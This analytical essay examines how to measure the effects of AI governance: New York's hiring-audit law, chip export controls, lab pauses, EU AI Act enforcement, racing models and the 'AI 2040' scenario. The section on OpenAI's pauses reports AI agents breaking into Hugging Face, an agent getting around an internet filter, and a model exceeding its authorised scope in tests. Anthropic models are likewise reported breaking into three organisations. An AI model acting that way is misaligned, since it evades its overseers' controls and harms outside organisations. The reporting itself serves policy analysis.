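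Four months later, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

Does that mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law? It covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If no report is online, the employer may have no such tool, may believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which is true. If 20 percent of the 267 employers used a covered tool (an assumed figure), the compliance rate was about 26 percent, but if 60 percent did, it was 9 percent:

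$$\frac{14}{0.2 \times 267} \approx 0.26 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{14}{0.6 \times 267} \approx 0.09$$

Few employers had reason to publish such an audit before the law, so the law probably caused most of the 18. But the audits are weak evidence about bias. They report *impact ratios*, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio is 0.75. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

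The clearest change in behaviour came from one of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions. It said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this reduced discrimination depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and nobody is required to audit them.

The law was also barely enforced. New York's State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, so an official count of violations would have suggested near-perfect compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations and received very few, according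 to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

The 2024 study is therefore evidence about an unenforced disclosure law, and only weak evidence about an enforced one. A better test may come soon, because the agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450. The enforcement cases the paper highlights concern matters such as delivery workers' pay, and none includes a penalty for a hiring tool. If the law's text stays the same and many more employers publish audits once the agency starts checking, the increase will be a fair measure of what enforcement adds.

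### China's computing power with and without chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The number of chips China has and the gap between the best American and Chinese models are both intermediate outcomes, although the gap is a step closer to the military and economic power that the controls are ultimately meant to affect.

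Even the number of AI chips available to China is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates by analysts who didn't show each other their results. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and came to the equivalent of 2.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI computing. The other worked backwards from how much computing Chinese companies seem to need, and came to 2.8 million. Despite this agreement, the analysts say they would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

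Nobody can count the chips that China would have without the controls, but spending gives a rough idea. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a compilation of public figures on a trading-news site, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for China's. That is a ratio of 7.5 to 1. But the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If Chinese firms got as much computing for their money as American firms do, the ratio in computing would also be 7.5, and China would have

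$$\frac{16}{7.5} \approx 2.1$$

times as much as it has now, or nearly 6 million H100 equivalents.

This is a crude estimate. Chinese firms might spend far more if they could buy better chips, which would make the effect of the controls larger. On the other hand, Nvidia can only get so many chips made, so some sales to China would have displaced American orders. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking tools shortly after the United States did. If they did so at Washington's urging, a baseline without American controls has to remove theirs too.

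China's own factories couldn't have made up the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is growing faster.

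### Smuggled, stockpiled and home-made chips

US chip controls as enforced have different effects from the controls as written. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their AI computing from data centres abroad and get a further fifth from smuggled chips. Without these two sources, China would have about 55 percent of its present capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of leading AI chips at just over 5 percent, but this figure leaves out smuggled chips. Omitting them makes the controls look more effective than they are.

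The largest single leak came through contract manufacturing rather than smuggling in the usual sense. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. The dies gave China computing power equivalent to about a million H100s. If all of them went into use, they account for more than a third of the 2.7 million in the later estimate.

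Stockpiles hide a restriction's effect until they run out. News of the American restrictions of December 2024 leaked that July, and Chinese firms used the months in between to buy enough advanced memory to last several years. A study that measures China's capacity a year after a new restriction will therefore underestimate the effect. China's largest technology companies are also believed to hold big reserves of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have smaller reserves, so the effect should appear there first.

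Domestic chip-making also complicates the baseline, because the controls give Chinese manufacturers a captive market. If China could buy freely from Nvidia, it would have more computing power today but perhaps a weaker chip industry in 2030. Beijing has its own reasons for wanting a stronger domestic industry. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a US rule of January 2026 that allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. China in effect blocked the imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Part of the shortage therefore results from Chinese policy, and lifting the American controls now wouldn't recreate the conditions that would have existed without them.

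### How much of the gap between models is due to the controls?

China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites similar estimates of three to six months for models with downloadable weights, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, and six to seven months between a leading Chinese model and an American one.

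Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in computing would give American developers a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers weren't training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

These figures can be turned into a rough estimate of what the controls contribute. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage in computing is worth

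$$\frac{13}{\log_2 16} = \frac{13}{4} \approx 3.3 \text{ months}$$

If the controls raised the American computing advantage from 7.5-fold to 16-fold, they added about 1.1 doublings, or three and a half months of lead before accounting for distillation and a little under two months after. By this estimate, most of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend so much more. The estimate shares every weakness of the spending comparison, and the controls may have had a larger effect on computing than assumed here. That would mean a larger effect on the gap, but the lead grows only with the logarithm of the computing advantage. Even if the controls had cut China's computing to a quarter of what it would have been, they would account for only about six and a half months of lead before accounting for distillation.

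Many improvements in methods also don't require large numbers of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in how developers build models and estimated that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of them. The controls may even have encouraged some improvements, since *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adapting with models that need less computing.

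However, the gap between the best American and Chinese models probably understates what export controls do. Heim compares AI chips to production lines. A firm with one line can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers. China can keep up with American models by concentrating its chips on one big training run, but still have too few left to serve users, run experiments or use AI across its economy. Nobody seems to have measured well how much the controls limit these other uses.

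### Process tracing

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing. An operator abroad now needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing China can use for its most advanced models, and that the rule would add six months to the US lead in computing if the government enforces it. By the conversion above, losing a third of its usable computing would set China's models back only about two months, before accounting for distillation.

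Ten days after the rule appeared, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model expected that month. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays this report and one insider's view that the rule could push the release into 2027. This is not enough evidence to count the delay as the rule's first measured effect.

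A single delayed model has no control group, but social scientists study such cases with a method called *process tracing*. The investigator lists the possible causes of the delay, works out what evidence each would have left at every step, and checks the record for it. A cause must pass a *hoop test* to remain a candidate, though passing doesn't prove much. Finding a *smoking gun* strongly confirms a cause, but failing to find one doesn't rule the cause out.

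The rule took effect on November 19, and existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. A model due in November should have finished most of its heavy training before the rule took effect, so the rule could explain the missed November date only if operators had cut Zhipu off in advance. American companies, however, had been blocking distillation since at least September. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts affect the later stages of training and so have an effect sooner, while limits on computing affect the first and largest stage. The crackdown on distillation is therefore the better explanation for the missed date, though the new rule would better explain any delay well into 2027.

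Another export control left much clearer evidence of its effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. It is hard to think of another reason why a company would switch off its best products for all its customers, so it is unusually clear that the models would otherwise have stayed available during that period. The effect didn't last, since a later Fable model was publicly available by the autumn.

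### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 are harder to explain, because three plausible causes came within weeks of each other. The company had already committed, in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, to safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. It had also had security incidents, and it had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators.

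In July, more than 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems on July 20. On August 7, the company said it couldn't rule out that its next model was at the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused the parts of its work on that model that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and said its largest planned run was on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The model, GPT-6 Astra, began reaching customers on September 3.

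On September 20, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within five days that it would pause all other tool-enabled training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

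The table sets out how well each piece of this record fits each cause if that cause had been acting alone.

| Evidence | Prior commitment | Security incidents | Fear of liability and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on Astra paused when OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Training paused within a month of tracing the Hugging Face attack | Possible | Expected | Possible |
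| OpenAI set about rewriting its safety rules after the attack | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Astra released days after the EU's first formal questions to developers | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| September pause came within five days and covered the use of tools | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
| GPT-6.1 shelved after it exceeded its authority in tests | Possible | Expected | Possible |

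The September pause is the most informative row, because its scope matches what had just gone wrong. Suppose that a pause of this kind had a 60 percent chance of happening if incidents were the main cause, 10 percent if it was the commitment and 20 percent if it was fear of regulators. These numbers are invented. Starting from equal odds, the probability that incidents were the main cause becomes

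$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 0.67$$

The incidents were probably the main trigger, and the commitment mattered most on August 7, when the company's own policy specified what to do. But the causes interact, because an escaped agent is more alarming to a company that expects to be sued over it. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the US consumer protection regulator had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The record also depends heavily on OpenAI's own account, and a company would rather be seen responding to a safety problem than following its lawyers' advice. The Associated Press tied the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites, which changes the timing but not the type of cause. Internal documents could settle the matter if an investigation makes them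 public.

The pauses are intermediate outcomes, and nobody knows whether they prevented harm. They also belong mostly in the unmanaged baseline, so a law requiring developers to stop training after an agent escapes would have changed little at OpenAI in September 2026.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, and under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That condition is nearly conclusive evidence that competition was the reason for the change, and it supports the worry that competition weakens voluntary commitments.

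Six months later, after its models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can therefore pause without a pledge, but this pause was too partial and short to show that the pledge was worthless. The pledge was meant for a situation in which stopping would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and that situation hasn't visibly arisen.

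Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made the link to China explicit, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese rivals. If so, chip controls could have a second effect by giving American companies room to pause. Qian, who quotes Amodei in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that they would use it. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and they seemed to assume that larger was always better. A longer lead would not make companies more cautious if the lead they wanted grew by the same amount.

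### The first months of EU enforcement

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

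The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. The first went to leading developers and covered security and outside testing. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data and had ignored the Commission's informal approaches. The second set is the best early test of the law because these companies had gone a year without publishing. If most of them publish within a few months of a formal request, enforcement will be the most likely reason.

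The Commission can already find out somewhat more than it could in May 2026, when it had to rely on companies' goodwill. At that time, OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that by November the companies had answered the first formal requests, and the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their escaped agents. Written answers still give the Commission much less than access to a model would. It is building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

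Developers must also report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told ECO that they had done so, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing. The number of reported incidents will therefore be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies are noticing more incidents.

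No fine has followed so far. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The law's exemptions for research are an obstacle, because the agents escaped during internal tests. The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the enforcement powers began, so it isn't evidence that those powers failed. The September escape at OpenAI came seven weeks after they began, which is very little time for a new regulator to change how a company trains its models.

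### State laws in America

Leading developers already did most of what California's SB 53 requires, so its effect should be easiest to see in its new requirement that they report critical incidents to the state. The first anonymized public summary of those reports is due in 2027. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), so any effect it has had so far comes from developers anticipating it.

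Illinois regulates AI in hiring differently from New York City. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or without telling employees. The detailed rules on notice were still a draft in June, when the state postponed a hearing on them. Connecticut's law on automated hiring tools takes effect in October 2027. Until then, researchers can compare employers in Illinois and Connecticut, which would be easier if somebody collected data on hiring outcomes now.

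Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would bar states, for three years, from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The bill would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also create a natural experiment, since any safety practices that developers then dropped would be ones they had kept because of the state laws.

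## Economic models of AI development with and without rules

Economists can use a formal model to compare AI development with and without a rule, since nobody can rerun 2026 with a stricter law to see whether OpenAI would have paused sooner. They write down who the developers are, what each can choose, and what each gains from every combination of choices. They first solve for what self-interested developers would do without the rule, which gives the unmanaged baseline. They then add the rule as a limit on those choices and solve again. The difference between the two solutions is the rule's counterfactual effect.

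Chipperfield and colleagues could check one of their two ozone simulations against measurements. The models below rest on assumptions about what companies want, and they have no such check.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

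A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ measures *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins when $e=0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e=1$.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team would have won one race in $n$ anyway, and in those races the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

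$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher $\mu$ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Knowledge of capability usually makes outcomes worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to the illustrative values $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
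|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. If it leads the runner-up by $\Delta$, it sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, the highest level at which the runner-up still gains nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake it. Dario Amodei's argument about the American lead over China has the same form.

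One exception is that extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Another exception is that when both enmity and $\mu$ are low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

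In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for each new model, so the table's last row is probably closer to the truth. In the economic model, teams already predict each other's safety correctly, and only knowledge of capability adds to the danger. The result is therefore not an argument against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which mostly reveal safety practices.

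### Adding a rule to the race

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to escape the race but don't model a law. One can be added to their model as a minimum safety level. Suppose the five uninformed teams from the table, whose safety is 0.4, are required to have at least 0.7. Every team would still like to undercut the others, so all of them stay exactly at 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent. Each team still wins one race in five, so its expected payoff rises from $0.4/5 = 0.08$ to $0.7/5 = 0.14$. The rule doesn't hurt the teams because the only drawback of safety in this model is lost speed, and slowing every team equally doesn't change any team's chance of winning.

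If one of the five teams is outside the law's reach, its best choice is a safety level of 0.55, and it wins 27.5 percent of the time. The overall risk is then

$$0.275 \times 0.45 + 0.725 \times 0.30 \approx 0.34$$

One holdout in five removes about a seventh of the law's benefit. The holdout is also safer than it was without the law, because its rivals are slower and it can beat them with less risk. This is more hopeful than the common claim that rules are useless unless they bind everybody, but it depends on the holdout being no more capable than the rest.

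Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach similar conclusions in a newer paper, "The AGI Race and Existential Risk", which models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too.

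They also find that firms may keep racing when they expect to lose by it, since a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. In an invented example, a catastrophe costs a firm 100 and winning is worth 40. If the firm stays out while its rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, so it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the chance rises to 30 percent, but it wins half of the races that end well:

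$$-0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 40 = -16$$

Each firm does better by joining the race than by staying out, though both would be better off if neither raced. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

The newer model does not support limiting developers' computing power as a general rule. When there are only a few firms, more resources can make the race safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. The researchers favour reducing the number of competitors while giving more support to those that remain, and see merit in a public project that puts safety first.

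### A weak rule on the wrong company

Racing models treat each AI as the work of one team, but many AI products pass through two companies. For example, a firm that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts with a general model from a developer such as OpenAI and adapts it for clinics. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one company or both.

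The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor. The general developer then brings the model to some level of safety. The specialist sees that level and adds to it, and the two companies share the revenue. Either company can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

The simplest version, which Laufer and colleagues included in their first draft, leaves out everything except safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1 in revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If the general developer adds $g$ and the total is $b$, their profits are

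$$\tfrac12 b - g^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 b - (b-g)^2$$

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next unit costs as much as the company's half of the revenue. This happens at 0.25 for each company, so total safety is 0.50.

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40 and makes the specialist alone responsible for meeting that level. Total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The general developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist has to reach 0.40 by itself or leave the market. The specialist still makes a small profit at 0.40, so it stays, but it has no reason to go further.

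The table gives the solution for several floors. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers illustrate the mechanism only.

| Floor on specialist | Floor on general developer | Added by general developer | Added by specialist | Total safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
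| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule backfires when the specialist's floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the general developer earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the floor guarantees at least as much safety as the companies provided without a rule, so it can't backfire. Here, a *weak* floor is one at or below the level of safety the market already provides.

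A floor of 0.60 on the specialist alone raises safety, but all the profit goes to the general developer, which adds just enough safety to keep the specialist from leaving.

Both companies are better off in the last row. Without a rule, each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so both add too little. They could promise each other to add more, but the general developer knows that the specialist, which moves last, would gain by breaking its promise. The two floors make the promises binding. They also lead to the same choices a single company would make if it owned both businesses.

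Laufer and colleagues show that the backfire doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In the full model, where the companies invest in performance as well as safety, a weak floor on the specialist can backfire whenever both companies would invest in each without a rule. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of investment. In simulations where the companies bargain over the split of revenue, the backfire appeared under all three bargaining rules tested. A floor on the general developer alone never backfires in their model.

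The mechanism works only if the specialist can make up for whatever the general developer leaves out. Laufer casts some doubt on this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, which notes that a downstream company can't easily find flaws inherited from the base model. If a clinic's supplier can't repair a carelessly built base model, its product may fail the standard or meet it only on paper. A general developer that expected the product to fail would have less reason to cut its spending, but one that expected it to pass on paper could cut spending and leave the product even less safe than the table implies.

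General developers also sell one model to many industries. If a floor of 0.49 covered only a tenth of a developer's customers, then under the same formulas the developer would cut its own contribution from 0.25 to 0.225 rather than to zero, because the other customers would still pay for safety. A rule on nearly all AI applications is therefore more likely to backfire seriously than a rule on medical software alone.

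### If customers do not pay for safety

The backfire can happen only if the market already rewards safety, and there is some evidence that buyers often don't pay for it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign.

If safety earns no revenue, neither company provides any without a rule, so a floor can't reduce safety. Suppose, for example, that performance earns the revenue, with the same costs and equal split as before. A floor of 0.30 on the specialist then raises safety from 0 to 0.30. The specialist's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.098, and the general developer's doesn't change.

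But the profitable outcome in the table's last row disappears too, because safety is now only a cost. The companies would have no reason to welcome the rule. In the model, the danger of weak rules and the possibility of rules that companies like both apply mainly to flaws that customers notice and care about, such as errors in a doctor's notes. For a risk that customers ignore, a weak rule is safer than the headline result suggests, and companies are more likely to oppose it.

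### If the harm falls on outsiders

Profits in the model leave out people who neither make nor buy the product. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 1 to them. The companies behave exactly as before, since nobody pays them for this benefit, but the best level of safety for society is now higher. Each company should add safety until the next unit costs 2, the combined value to customers and outsiders. That happens when each adds 1, for a total of 2. Each company's profit is then

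$$\tfrac12 \times 2 - 1^2 = 0$$

The floors that maximise the companies' profits give a total of 1, half of what society would choose. Companies may therefore sincerely support a rule that is better than no rule but still much too weak. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is some evidence that Anthropic can tolerate the law, but little evidence of whether the law is strict enough.

### If some companies ignore the rule

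Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for breaking the rule, so everybody complies. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of specialists obey a floor of 0.60, while the rest ignore it and add their usual 0.25. The general developer sells the same model to all of them and knows $p$. Its own best contribution is now $(1-p)/4$, unless nearly everybody complies, and average safety is

$$0.6p + (1-p)\left(0.25 + \frac{1-p}{4}\right) = 0.5 - 0.15p + 0.25p^2$$

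This is below the unregulated 0.50 whenever fewer than 60 percent comply. A floor that would raise safety under full compliance can lower it when enforcement is poor, because the general developer cuts its spending for all its customers while only some of them make up the difference. The loss is small, at most about 5 percent with these numbers.

Doubts about New York City's hiring-algorithm law suggest that low compliance is a realistic worry for rules on downstream companies, although the model only loosely fits an audit requirement like that law's. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* argues that companies also split systems into parts or spread functions across jurisdictions to stay below regulatory thresholds, which would further reduce effective compliance. It does not measure how often AI companies do this.

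A safety floor of 0.50 on the general developer avoids the problem. Specialists still add their usual 0.25, so safety reaches 0.75 even if no regulator inspects them. This is a good reason to regulate upstream when inspectors are scarce, especially since far fewer companies develop general models than use them.

### Direction, conditions and size

Economic models can show that a result follows from stated assumptions, which is enough to refute a general claim. For instance, a single worked example disproves the claim that a safety floor can't make a product less safe. Models can also show which conditions a result depends on. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* finds that measures to increase price competition among downstream companies help consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are high, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Measures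 that increase price competition may therefore stop helping consumers as computing gets cheaper.

In this model, a lenient standard can backfire if it applies only to the companies that adapt AI for users. SB 53 resembles a lenient standard, but it applies to the developers of general-purpose AI, so it isn't the kind that backfires. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both groups.

We can't use these models to estimate the size of any real effect. In the race between two uninformed teams with $e = 1$, changing $\mu$ from 1 to 2 moves the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero, but nobody knows what $\mu$ is for real AI developers. In the two-company model, the backfire can remove up to a quarter of the product's safety if the companies split revenue equally, but at most a tenth if the general developer gets only a fifth of the revenue. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model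 is "not a measure of any existing law". Estimating a real effect would require data on what general developers spend on safety before and after a downstream rule takes effect, and they don't publish those figures in a usable form.

The models also stop after one round, whereas real legislatures can later change a rule. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, notes that a weak rule might make a stronger one easier to pass, or might reduce support for one by letting people say that rules already exist. Dickens finds the evidence unclear on which is more likely. In the table above, a floor of 0.40 on the specialist is one of the worst rules available, but it would be worth having if it led to the floors in the last row a year later. Narrative scenarios can follow such a sequence, but their assumptions are even less constrained.

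## Scenarios and conditional forecasts of AI under governance

Nobody has yet built a *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, so no past cases can show whether governance makes losing control of one less likely. Formal games leave out most of politics. People therefore rely on judgement. Some write a scenario, a detailed story of how a policy might play out. Others ask forecasters for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome if another event occurs, such as a policy being adopted.

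### How "AI 2040" delays superintelligence

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario of this kind. In it, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A.

In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese AI company, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare in 2029 what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops for a while, though customers can still use existing models. The two countries install devices in each other's data centres to check that no new training is happening. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

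In this scenario, AI training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Developers slow down whenever they need to be surer of safety, publish nearly all their research, and let companies in other countries catch up. They keep progress reversible by relying more on bigger data centres than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each would lose its new computing power if the deal collapsed.

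In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable. They spend the next five years using the AIs they already have to work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

Most of Plan A's claimed benefit comes from the extra time it would allow. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The extra years would allow much more safety research. Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, estimates that people would spend a million researcher-years on safety under Plan A, compared with 200 in a race, and would have 200,000 times as much computing power for that work.

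The table gives Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, for several courses of action if each began in early 2029. A takeover means that AI systems with goals nobody intended seize control. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

| Course of action | Years from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of it happening |
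|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified international slowdown | About 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

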